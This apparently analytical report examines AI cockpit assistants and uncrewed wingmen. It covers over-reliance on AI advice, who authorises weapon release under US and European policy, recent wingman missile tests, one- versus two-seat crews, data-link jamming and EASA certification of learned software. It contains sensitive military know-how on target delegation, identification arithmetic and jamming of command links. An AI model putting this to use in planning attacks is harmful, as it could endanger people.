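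Forcing people to pause can reduce over-reliance. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice about meals, including a wait before the advice appeared. Together these methods reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A pause would probably have saved the aircraft in the Tornado case, but a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the battery's radar or killed its crew during the delay.

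### Checking advice in seconds

Whether a pilot can check a recommendation depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose an enemy fires from 15 kilometres, and the missile and the pilot's aircraft close at 1,300 metres a second. The assistant recommends a hard turn to the left. These figures are illustrative:

- time until impact: 15,000 / 1,300 = 11.5 seconds
- time to read the advice, find the sensor data and compare them: 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 seconds
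- time left to turn: 3.5 seconds

At shorter range, a pilot who checked the assistant's advice would probably be too late to use it. At longer range, the pilot may have a minute or more to question an early recommendation about which target to attack.

More time does not help without independent evidence. The Patriot crew had about a minute, according to the inquiry, while The Cove, an Australian Army site, reports three minutes from classification to destruction. In either case, the crew could not have checked the label against a wider air picture, because they did not have one.

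A pilot who has no time to check the advice can still be right to follow it, depending on how bad each possible mistake would be. If losing the aircraft is 100 times as bad as making a needless turn, the pilot should turn whenever the chance of a real missile is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. If killing a friendly crew is 20 times as bad as letting an enemy escape, the pilot should fire at a contact only when the chance that it is hostile is above 20 in 21, or about 95 per cent. So if an assistant is right nine times in ten, the pilot should follow its advice to turn but not its advice to fire.

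Pilots and commanders can work out such thresholds before take-off, when they have time to examine the assistant's record for each type of advice. In the air, the pilot would then only need to judge whether the record covers the situation. An assistant could also show how long the pilot can wait before the advice becomes useless, so that a pilot with 40 seconds does not act as if there were only 5. Setting thresholds in advance makes it defensible to follow advice on defensive turns and flares without checking it. But a pilot who approves a weapon shot within two seconds, using only the assistant's label, has consented without checking the target.

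## Who decides to release a weapon

Air forces promise that a person will always decide whether an uncrewed wingman fires. But a missile shot involves several decisions, and a person could make one of them while software makes the rest.

### From detection to impact

The table divides an attack on an enemy aircraft into eight steps. The wingman's column follows American rules for semi-autonomous weapons, and the assistant's column follows the advisory role that designers have described.

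| Step | Pilot | Cockpit assistant | Uncrewed wingman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sets the area to search | Combines the tracks | Searches with its own sensors |
| Identify | Settles doubtful cases | Labels contacts and shows its confidence | Labels contacts and sends its data |
| Choose target | Selects an aircraft or a particular group | Ranks the contacts | Proposes targets |
| Authorise | Gives or refuses permission | Checks the shot against the mission's limits | Waits |
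| Assign weapon | Accepts or changes the proposal | Proposes an aircraft and a missile | Reports what it can reach |
| Release | Gives the order, or sets limits on when to fire | Shows when a shot is possible | Fires, and may choose the moment |
| Guide | Watches for changes | Warns if the track becomes unreliable | Sends the missile updates |
| Abort | Cancels the attack | Recommends cancelling | Stops if the attack breaks its limits |

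Choosing the target is the key step in releasing a weapon. For semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires an operator to select the target or group of targets. Software may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon.

A pilot's selection of a target can mean very little if software has already made most of the choice, as when an uncrewed wingman detects 30 contacts and shows the pilot only one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore proposes counting software as an autonomous weapon if it selects targets and directs an attack without further human intervention, even if another machine fires the missile. An assistant that only ranks contacts for a pilot would fall outside this definition, however strongly its ranking influenced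 the pilot.

### Authority, trigger, responsibility and veto

Weapons-release authority is the right to decide that a particular weapon may be used against a particular target or set of targets. The person who holds it doesn't have to be the one who presses the button. For example, a ground controller may have to clear a shot before the pilot is allowed to take it. The person who presses the button doesn't always choose the exact moment of release either. In one long-established bombing mode, the pilot holds the button down to consent, and the computer drops the bomb at the point it has calculated.

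Legal responsibility extends to more people than the one with release authority. A commander may be responsible for an unlawful order, and a pilot for carrying it out. Commanders can delegate the decision to fire, but they keep their own duties under the law of war. A Small Wars Journal summary of American policy (2026) describes commanders at every level as personally accountable.

A veto is weaker than release authority, because the shot goes ahead unless the pilot objects in time. If the pilot is dodging a missile and doesn't respond, a shot that needs approval won't be fired, but one subject only to a veto will be.

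### Three ways to give permission

Suppose a wingman is approaching four enemy fighters. The pilot could approve each shot separately, which would let them see recent evidence about every target. But if each check takes 6 seconds, all four take 24 seconds. At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, the aircraft come 14.4 kilometres closer in that time.

The pilot could instead approve a limited set of shots, for example at four specified tracks, west of the river, within the next three minutes, with no more than one missile per track. If giving that approval takes 10 seconds, the aircraft close 6 kilometres in that time. The wingman then chooses the order and timing of the shots. The pilot's decision is still specific, but the evidence it was based on could be nearly three minutes old by the last shot.

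American rules allow approval of this kind for a "specific target group". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the directive's example of a particular flight of enemy aircraft. It suggests a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" would probably not qualify, but notes that the Pentagon has not explained how narrowly operators must define the group.

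Under supervision, the software selects targets and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. This resembles level 4 in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, where the computer acted unless the pilot objected. The value of supervision depends on whether the pilot is looking. If the software displays a notice 10 seconds before each shot and a busy pilot glances at the display every 20 seconds, the pilot will see only half the notices in time. An alarm would help, but the pilot would have to notice it among all the other warnings in the cockpit.

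### National rules

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, according to Just Security. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. It does not ban them, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

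The same aircraft can fall into different categories depending on how its owner uses it. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can complete an attack by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision. A new order or a software update could therefore remove a human decision without visibly changing the aircraft. Outsiders might not find out, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

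On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short timetable. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting American forces.

Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make the requirement for human judgment more specific. Operators would need enough information to supervise a weapon and a way to intervene or stop it. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would let investigators check whether a pilot had seen the evidence before approving a shot. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of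 the technology.

European and Japanese policies are mostly broader statements of principle:

- Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision in real time or limits set in advance.
- France's defence ethics committee in 2021 rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command.
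- Germany's governing parties agreed in 2018 and again in 2021 to reject autonomous weapons outside human control.
- Italy has supported an approach, also backed by France and Germany, that would ban weapons outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons.
- Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

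These positions rule out a wingman that chooses its own war aims or ignores its commander, which no air force is proposing. They leave unclear whether a pilot may approve four targets at once. International forums also have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The joint fighter programmes have not settled who decides to release a weapon. For FCAS, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up a panel in 2019 to study how people could stay in control, but it only advised designers and did not bind air forces. France and Germany have since dropped the fighter. The treaty behind GCAP mainly concerns how Britain, Italy and Japan run the programme. The three countries could therefore fly the same aircraft under different rules, and the software would have to let each country set its own limits.

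### Who authorised the missile shots

Four types of uncrewed fighter-like aircraft fired air-to-air missiles in tests between November 2025 and November 2026.

| Aircraft | Date | Target | Who authorised the shot | From where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, Turkey | Late November 2025 | Jet target drone | Not disclosed | Probably the ground |
| MQ-28, Australia | 8 December 2025 | Jet target drone | Operator on an E-7A radar aircraft | The air |
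| YFQ-44A, United States | Announced July 2026 | Digital | A human operator, not identified | Probably the ground |
| YFQ-42A, United States | November 2026 | Digital | Not identified; US policy requires a human operator | Probably the ground |

The Australian test is the clearest case of a commander in the air authorising a wingman's shot. The MQ-28 destroyed its target with an AIM-120, an American radar-guided missile, over the Woomera range, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025). Boeing, which builds the MQ-28, said that a crewed F/A-18F fighter flying with it detected the target and shared the track. But someone aboard the E-7A, which had taken charge of the drone after take-off, authorised the shot.

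Turkey's Kızılelma shot down its target off the Black Sea coast, with F-16s flying nearby. Baykar, its manufacturer, normally operates the aircraft from a ground station, so the person who authorised the shot was probably there. The F-16s' presence is not evidence that one of their pilots authorised the shot.

The American descriptions are less specific. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". A statement quoted in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* describes the aircraft as firing "as instructed". Neither identifies the operator. D'Urso reports that a fighter pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A in October, so the July order to fire probably came from the ground.

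Before the YFQ-42A fired a missile over the China Lake range in California, earlier flights checked whether the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely, according to the Air Force, quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). This does not show who gave the order to fire or from where. The target was digital, as *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* confirms (D'Urso, 2026).

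General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes for the Pentagon, said that the YFQ-44A test showed wingmen could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". That description is compatible with the Air Force's promise of a human decision if the pilot selects the target and the software only handles the launch. It could also describe a pilot approving several targets at once and letting the wingman choose when to attack each. The Air Force did not specify in its promise which arrangement it meant.

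None of these shots tested how well a person or a machine chooses targets. The Americans fired at digital targets, and the Australians and Turks fired at drones they had launched as targets.

### The experiment with twelve pilots

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) studied how final control over weapon release affects a pilot's other work. Twelve pilots flew a single-seat simulator along a path shown on the display. They also watched five lights and four gauges, and attacked ground targets shaped like cubes, spheres or pyramids, using a different weapon for each shape.

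With manual control, the pilot found and identified the target, selected the weapon and fired. With partial automation, the computer did everything except fire. With full automation, the computer also fired, but the pilot still had to watch and then report how many targets it had destroyed correctly. Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and a six-minute trial with each level of automation. Half of the pilots used partial automation first, and the rest used full automation first.

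| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the flight path | Best with full automation, then partial, then manual |
| Responding to lights and gauges | 3.28 seconds with partial automation, 3.81 with full |
| Reported workload | No significant difference |

Hancock concludes that the results support leaving the final release to the pilot. Pilots responded faster to lights and gauges when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did, which fits that conclusion and may mean that taking part in the attack kept them more alert. However, neither form of automation produced significantly faster responses than manual control. Pilots also followed the flight path more accurately when the computer fired, and they treat flying as their most important task. Whether responding half a second faster to a warning light justifies a less accurate flight path depends on the mission.

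The experiment provides less evidence about whether a pilot would stop a bad shot. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. With full automation, 11 of the 12 pilots noticed, but they could report the error only after the computer had fired. With so few pilots, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 38 per cent. The targets were also simple shapes, with no friendly aircraft among them, and the volunteers were civilian pilots with between about 100 and 5,500 flying hours. A test closer to a mission commander's job would have the assistant mislabel friendly aircraft and count how many the pilot approved for attack.

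### When the situation changes after approval

Suppose a pilot approves an attack, and 10 seconds later jamming cuts the link to the wingman, which is still 30 seconds from firing range. If communications are lost, the American directive forbids a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft from attacking a target that no operator had selected. The pilot had already selected this target, so the wingman may continue, although the pilot can no longer call it back. The Air Force promises that the operator keeps control of the aircraft "at all times", but that cannot be literally true while the link is down.

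If a wingman loses its link after the pilot approves an attack, holding fire would preserve the pilot's power to cancel but let an enemy disarm the wingmen by jamming them. For most targets, a better compromise is to give the approval an expiry time, as with other orders. A 45-second limit lets the wingman finish the attack but prevents it from firing five minutes later. For a target close to friendly aircraft, the pilot could require a working link until the weapon is released.

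**Only the wingman can see the target.** The pilot then decides on the basis of one machine's report. Suppose there are 100 contacts in the area and 20 are hostile. The wingman correctly labels 90 per cent of the hostile contacts, but also labels 5 per cent of the others as hostile:

- hostile contacts labelled hostile: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- other contacts labelled hostile: 0.05 × 80 = 4
- chance that a contact labelled hostile really is: 18 / 22 = 82 per cent

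If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also labels the contact hostile, the chance that it is hostile rises to 16.2 / 16.4, or 99 per cent. A second wingman with the same type of sensor may not be independent, because the same decoy or unusual flight path could fool both. If no second sensor is available, the pilot could ask for the raw image or signal, or refuse the shot. If the pilot approved the shot because the software reported high confidence, the identification would be left to the wingman, even though a person had authorised the attack.

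Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that breaks up before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the separate tanks, or how the commander would be held responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

In the air, the original group can become untraceable much faster. If a wingman loses track of a fighter flying at 300 metres a second, after 30 seconds the fighter could be anywhere within 9 kilometres of its last known position. Another aircraft found inside that circle might be friendly. An approval should therefore lapse if the track breaks, and the wingman would need fresh permission even if the new contact looked similar.

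The pilot has even less control after launch. An AIM-120 receives updates from an aircraft for part of its flight, then homes in with its own radar. Stopping the updates makes a miss more likely but does not guarantee one, because the missile may find a target by itself. The pilot's last reliable chance to prevent a strike may therefore come before the wingman fires.

An uncrewed wingman under attack can turn, jam or release flares without permission to use a weapon, but it needs that permission to fire back. Firing back would not necessarily stop a missile already on its way, although it might force the attacker to turn and stop guiding the missile.

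The American directive makes the approval process easier for some supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, but a crewed fighter is harder to classify because attacking it will probably kill the pilot. The wingman has no crew to protect, so the case for letting it fire back without permission is weaker than for a crewed aircraft, though it is stronger if the wingman is shielding the commander's jet.

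Suppose one pilot approves an attack, then hands command of the wingman to a pilot in another fighter 20 seconds before it can fire. If the approval carries over, the new commander is in charge of an attack whose evidence they have never seen, and if it lapses, they have 20 seconds to decide. Preferably, the first pilot should finish the engagement before handing over. Otherwise, the display should show the new commander the target, the evidence and the expiry time, and the wingman should wait for them to confirm the attack. Either pilot should be able to abort the attack during the transfer, because a mistaken abort usually does less harm than a mistaken shot.

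### Does speed require wider delegation?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people will soon be too slow to decide on each target. For air combat, the argument has four premises:

1. Some engagements leave too little time for a person to decide.
2. Waiting for that person causes a harmful delay.
3. Jamming will often prevent the wingman from asking.
4. An opponent that lets machines choose targets will gain a decisive advantage.

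Pilots have too little time to decide when a missile is already close, but such engagements are mostly defensive. They are a good reason to let software release flares, but do not by themselves justify letting an uncrewed wingman search for aircraft to attack.

How much a delay matters depends on the shot. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to consent and the aircraft are closing at 600 metres a second, they come 1.8 kilometres closer. That could decide a duel between fighters with similar missiles. In an attack that takes two minutes to set up, 3 seconds is 2.5 per cent of the setup time, and the pilot may have time to give permission while the wingman is still getting into position. The pilot can remove most of the remaining delay by approving a limited set of targets in advance, without letting the wingman add to it.

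Jamming is a stronger argument for delegation, because faster pilots and better displays cannot solve it. CSIS describes the constant link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. But if a wingman gained more freedom to attack whenever its link failed, an enemy could trigger that freedom by jamming the link. Gallego warns that adversaries could deliberately cause incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. A commander can prepare for jamming by approving attacks on specific targets, with a time limit on each approval. This does not help against a target that appears after the link has failed, so a commander who refuses wider delegation will miss some chances to fire.

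There is little evidence for a decisive advantage. CSIS argues that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine while the United States deliberates, but says in the same paper that nobody has fielded full autonomy from search to strike and that Russia's V2U attack drone is the closest attempt. Just Security, however, reports that the V2U can select and attack targets without an operator. Even if it can, a drone that attacks objects on the ground is a poor guide to combat between fighters, where friendly and enemy aircraft may be mixed together and moving fast.

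Speed also makes errors harder to stop. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Supporters of delegation agree that people may be too slow, but the critics treat this as a reason for restraint. To choose between these positions, an air force would need to know how often its software selects the wrong aircraft and how many of those errors a pilot would catch in the time available, but the missile tests of 2025 and 2026 measured neither.

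## One seat or two

A fighter pilot may have to approve an uncrewed wingman's shot while dodging a missile. Air forces could avoid this conflict by having one person fly the fighter and another command the wingmen, so they have to decide whether to split the jobs.

The number of seats in a fighter doesn't show who commands its drones. Many two-seat fighters are trainers, and in combat versions the person in the back may run the radar or jammers without ever commanding a drone. The mission commander doesn't have to be the pilot, either. In the US Navy's two-seat jets, an experienced back-seater can be mission commander for a whole package of aircraft while the pilot flies.

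### The case for a second person

The argument for two people starts with attention. A commander has to remember what each wingman is doing and notice when something goes wrong. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators often failed to notice problems even though they were not flying an aircraft themselves.

Air combat interrupts that attention. Suppose a pilot has two wingmen, each of which needs help about once a minute at random times, and spends 20 seconds turning to evade a missile. On average 0.67 requests will arrive in that time, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.67), or 49 per cent. A back-seater could deal with some of them, but both people are in the same turn, and at 9g neither can do much with a touchscreen. The back-seater's main contribution may be to keep track of the wingmen during the turn and give the orders as soon as it ends.

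The argument also depends on present automation being unable to fill the gap, and that premise is the most likely to become outdated. Boeing relies on it to promote the two-seat F-15EX. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing's Brian Hartwig said at the Dubai air show in November 2025 that the large rear-seat display would be useful for managing drones, particularly while autonomy is in its early days. By that reasoning, the need for a back-seater should shrink as the software improves. But fighters stay in service for decades, so an air force choosing a cockpit now has to guess what software will be capable of in the 2040s.

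A second person would still have some advantages even with better software. For example, two people could take turns to rest before the fighting starts on very long missions, which GCAP may fly. TWZ's *Tempest Future Fighter Aims For “Really Extreme Range,” Twice F-35 Payload* reports that the RAF is considering giving it enough internal fuel to cross the Atlantic. At 250 metres a second, a 5,500-kilometre crossing would take about six hours.

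A second seat would also give junior aircrew a place to learn. Harris (2023), in *Single Pilot Airline Operations*, points out that every pilot of a single-pilot airliner would have to be a captain, whereas regional airlines now often employ less experienced pilots as first officers. Similarly, every new pilot in a single-seat force would have to command wingmen without an experienced colleague on board.

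### The case for one seat

A second crew member needs an ejection seat, displays, controls, oxygen and a longer canopy. In a fighter of fixed size, these take up room that could hold fuel. The two-seat F-16D carries about a sixth less internal fuel than the single-seat F-16C. The penalty should be proportionally smaller in an aircraft as large as GCAP, but space is short there too. In *Global Combat Air Programme*, De Guida and Sanders (2025), two of the officers responsible for the aircraft's requirements, describe weapons, sensors and other equipment competing for space, weight and power.

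The extra aircrew for two-seat fighters may cost more than the second seat itself. An air force with 100 fighters and 1.5 crews for each needs 150 aircrew if the fighters have one seat and 300 if they have two. Flying costs need not double, because one flight can train both members of a crew, but the air force must still recruit, teach and pay twice as many people, and it risks two lives in each aircraft.

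A two-person crew also has to coordinate. If the pilot turns south to escape a missile without telling the back-seater, the back-seater may send a wingman into the same airspace. Each may assume the other is watching the fuel. F-15E crews needed long practice to coordinate, although sensor fusion would now spare them some of it.

Supporters of a single seat expect an assistant to take over much of the remaining work, but Harris thinks early assistants such as CASSY and CAMA had limited success, largely because of the weaknesses of 1990s computers. Computers have improved enormously since then, but faster hardware only partly solves the problem of inferring what the pilot intends.

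Whether an assistant could replace the second person depends on how much work there is to share. Suppose, for illustration, that flying and fighting take 30 seconds of every minute and each wingman takes another 10. An assistant halves the time each wingman takes, and in a crew of two, each person spends 5 seconds a minute talking to the other. The table gives the seconds of work per minute, listing the pilot's first for crews of two.

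| Crew | Two wingmen | Four wingmen |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 70 |
| One person with an assistant | 40 | 50 |
| Two people | 35 and 25 | 35 and 45 |
| Two people with an assistant | 35 and 15 | 35 and 25 |

If performance suffers once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the limit is 42 seconds of work a minute. Either an assistant or a second person would be enough for a fighter with two wingmen, but one with four would need both. A single pilot with an assistant and two wingmen is very close to the limit, and would exceed it by spending 3 seconds a minute checking the assistant's advice.

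### What air forces have chosen so far

Most of the public evidence consists of concepts, proposals and demonstrations. The table shows how firm each one is.

| Aircraft | Seats | Latest relevant step | Status of the crew's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-20S, China | 2 | Led a parade formation, September 2025 | Published concept |
| J-36, China | Probably 2 | In development | Outside observers' belief |
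| F-15EX, United States | 2 | Boeing's proposal, November 2025 | Sales proposal |
| F/A-18F, Australia | 2 | Flew with an MQ-28, December 2025 | Drone's commander was on another aircraft |
| Rafale, France | 1 or 2 | Trial with a wingman planned for 2028 | Unclear |
| F-22, United States | 1 | Directed a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Firm plan |
| F-35, United States | 1 | Demonstration with an MQ-20, reported June 2026 | Early demonstrations |
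| GCAP | 1 expected | Officials' statement, April 2025 | Stated expectation |

China has gone furthest towards giving the job to a back-seater. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a paper from Japan's defence research institute, describes a concept in which AI helps the J-20S's second crew member process information and control several drones in real time. China presented the aircraft as an airborne command centre at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. Chinese state television has also depicted a two-seat J-20 flying with three GJ-11 stealth drones, according to TWZ's *H-6 Bomber-Launched Drones Could Be In China's Air Combat Future*.

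It is less certain that China added the second seat for commanding drones. Janes notes that the J-20S can also train pilots for the single-seat version, and cites a Chinese expert who expects the second person to manage the radar and missile attacks. TWZ's *China’s J-20S two-seat stealth fighter poised for operational service* notes that some early assessments suggested an electronic warfare role. One person could do several of these jobs, but commanding drones would again have to compete for attention. The evidence on the J-36 is weaker still, since FlightGlobal reports only a belief that its second crew member will manage drones.

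Chinese plans also weaken one argument for the second seat. CNA's *The race for sixth generation fighter supremacy* (2025) summarises concepts in which the crewed fighter sends orders from outside the enemy's weapons range. If the fighter can stay there, combat will interrupt the pilot less often, though a second person becomes more valuable if the enemy reaches the fighter.

19FortyFive's commentary *J-20S* presents the difference between the countries as a bet, with America trusting AI to manage the drones and China trusting a second human. This contrast is too simple, because the Chinese concept also gives the back-seater an AI assistant, and Boeing is offering an American two-seater for the same job.

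The US Air Force will nevertheless begin with one seat. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22 pilots are due to be the service's first to command the new wingmen from the air. Every F-22 in service has a single seat, so choosing that aircraft meant choosing a crew of one. The choice does not show that the Air Force compared one person with two and found one sufficient.

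Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* claims that the F-35 can control drones. It cites a demonstration in which equipment and software designed for future F-35 flight tests controlled a drone in flight. The demonstration is evidence about the connection between jet and drone, but it offers little evidence about how much attention the pilot would have left.

GCAP's planners also expect one person to be enough. *Lofty requirements* (Molinelli, 2025) reports this position from an RAF podcast with the head of Britain's requirements team and industry representatives. Britain's demonstrator also has a single cockpit (Jennings, *BAE Systems reveals demonstrator design for GCAP future fighter*), but it is meant to reduce technical risk, so it could have one seat even if the final fighter had two. De Guida and Sanders describe GCAP as a "quarterback", after the American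 football player who directs the attack, and want authority over the other aircraft concentrated on board, but either one or two people could exercise that authority.

France already flies one-seat and two-seat Rafales, so it could test both arrangements with the same drone before settling the cockpit design of its next fighter. GCAP may not have that option. It is unclear whether France plans such a test. In Germany, Airbus' *Everything you need to know about uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) gives the job of setting objectives to "the pilot" of the Eurofighter, which also comes in one-seat and two-seat versions.

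### Comparing one person with two

No public experiment appears to compare one- and two-person fighter crews commanding the same wingmen. A flight test by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa came closest to the proposed division of work. Aerospace Testing International reports that a pilot flew an L-39 jet trainer with an air battle manager in the rear seat, alongside two L-29 jets under AI control. Earlier tests had used a scripted virtual fighter in place of the battle manager. To measure the value of the second person, the team would have to repeat the missions with the L-39's pilot doing both jobs.

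Helicopter practice favours larger crews. The US Army studied a single pilot for the scout helicopter that became the Comanche, then chose a crew of two. In the German trials of 2018, three people on board shared flying the helicopter and directing a single drone. Helicopters fly close to the ground and often need constant steering, so a second person takes more work off the pilot in a helicopter than in a fighter on autopilot.

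In a simulator study published in 2017, Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA compared how airline pilots handled system failures alone and as a crew. Pilots flying alone reported significantly higher workload and rated their safety and performance worse, but they overcame the failures in every case. The simulated cockpit was designed for two people, so the study probably overstates the benefit of a second person in a cockpit designed for one. But the pilots faced no enemy fire and had no other aircraft to command, so it may understate the benefit for fighter pilots who do.

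A second person may also be less useful as a check on an assistant than designers hope. Working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's experiment, and Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar result for professional pilots in 2001. In a fighter, two people looking at the same false track could easily make the same mistake. The case for a second seat is therefore stronger if the two people do different work than if one checks the other.

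### A commander somewhere else

The second person could instead sit in another aircraft or on the ground. A radar aircraft has room for several commanders with large screens, and they don't have to work during 9g turns. Australia put the drone's commander aboard a radar aircraft for its missile test in December 2025.

Airlines are considering a similar arrangement. In a simulator study by the German aerospace centre, DLR (2025), 14 airline pilots took turns flying alone and helping from the ground, where one person supported up to eight aircraft. The scenarios included fires and fuel leaks. The pilots said they could help quickly and safely, but as remote co-pilots they saw themselves mainly as service providers. DLR concluded that today's methods for managing a crew could not be applied directly to this arrangement. The favourable findings are pilots' opinions of a new system, and DLR's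 release does not compare it with having two pilots in the same cockpit.

Sharing one helper makes sense for airliners because they seldom need help at the same time. If each of eight aircraft independently has an emergency 1 per cent of the time, two or more emergencies will overlap only 0.3 per cent of the time. But four fighters in a formation usually meet the enemy together, so all four pilots may need help in the same minute. Harris notes that single-pilot airliners will save much money only if they need fewer than one extra person on the ground for each pilot. An air force that needed a remote commander for every fighter could do without the second seat but would still have to train the second person.

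Distance makes the link harder to maintain. Radio waves used for most data links travel roughly in straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits their range. For heights in metres, the limit in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂):

- radar aircraft at 10,000 metres, wingman at 300: 4.12 × (100 + 17.3) = 483 kilometres
- ground antenna at 20 metres, wingman at 300: 4.12 × (4.5 + 17.3) = 90 kilometres

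A satellite or another aircraft can relay the signal over the horizon, but the relay gives the enemy something else to jam or destroy. The beyond-line-of-sight link in the F-35 demonstration that Singsit described was meant to relay the signal this way.

A longer radio link is also easier to jam. With the same radio and antennas, a signal from 300 kilometres away is (300/50)² = 36 times weaker than one from 50 kilometres, so a jammer near the wingman needs only a thirty-sixth of the power to drown it out. A back-seater in a nearby fighter still needs a radio link to the wingmen, but a shorter one, and the enemy cannot jam the conversation between the two seats.

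Warrior Maven's *Which is better two man fighter crew vs AI-enabled computer co-pilot* warns that command may temporarily disappear if the link to a distant commander fails. De Guida and Sanders want GCAP to rely little on distant links once it is in contested airspace. The fighter pilot is the obvious fallback, but would have to take over every wingman at once, probably under attack, without having followed what each was doing. A pilot who might have to take over needs the same displays and training as one who commands from the start. A distant commander can therefore reduce the pilot's workload while the link works, but the cockpit must still be designed for the full workload.

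## Certifying an AI cockpit assistant

An air force can count on an assistant to replace a second crew member only if an authority certifies the software, which means formally finding that its design meets the safety requirements. The most detailed European guidance on certifying AI comes from the civil regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). This guidance is not binding for combat aircraft, but military authorities borrow heavily from civil rules.

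### What ordinary flight software has to show

Engineers first assess what would happen if a system failed. On an airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, while an inconvenient one may be much more common. As EASA explains in its March 2024 concept paper, engineers apply such probabilities to hardware, which fails at random, but do not calculate a failure rate for software. Instead, they develop software more rigorously when its failure would be more serious.

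The usual standard for this work is DO-178C, which Europe publishes as ED-12C. It has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in a decision must be shown to change the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | No set coverage, but tests must cover the main requirements |
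| E | None | The standard sets no objectives |

For a rule that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 150 metres and its landing gear is up, level A testing requires at least three cases: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Testers must also be able to trace the requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check it. Tracing from the code back to the requirements exposes code that serves no requirement, which could do something nobody intended.

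DO-178C gives good reason to trust the software by requiring disciplined development, but it does not measure how often the software fails. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) therefore overstates what the standard provides when it presents this system as proof that quantitative safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems.

### Why a trained network does not fit

A neural network's code is short and repetitive. It multiplies, adds and passes the results on, and a single test image may run every line. Full code coverage is therefore almost no help in predicting how the network will handle the next image. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement.

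Testers could ignore the inside of the network and count its failures. If failures occur at a rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−pn). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

- hours needed: n = ln(20) / p, or about 3 / p
- for a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, the usual figure for major failures: 300,000 hours
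- for a limit of one in a billion hours: 3 billion hours

A hundred simulators running day and night would complete the first test in about four months and the second in about 3,400 years. Either result would hold only if the simulated flights resembled real ones.

EASA's 2024 guidance set limits that reflect this difficulty. At first, the agency would accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in parts below levels A and B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only in parts at level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a part a lower level because an independent part would catch its failure, but EASA did not allow this for learned parts.

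### The levels of AI

EASA classifies a learned system by the severity of failure and by how the system shares work with its user. The 2024 concept paper starts from the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished in 2000, then adds the user's authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other partner's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority |
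|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports information acquisition or analysis | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial |
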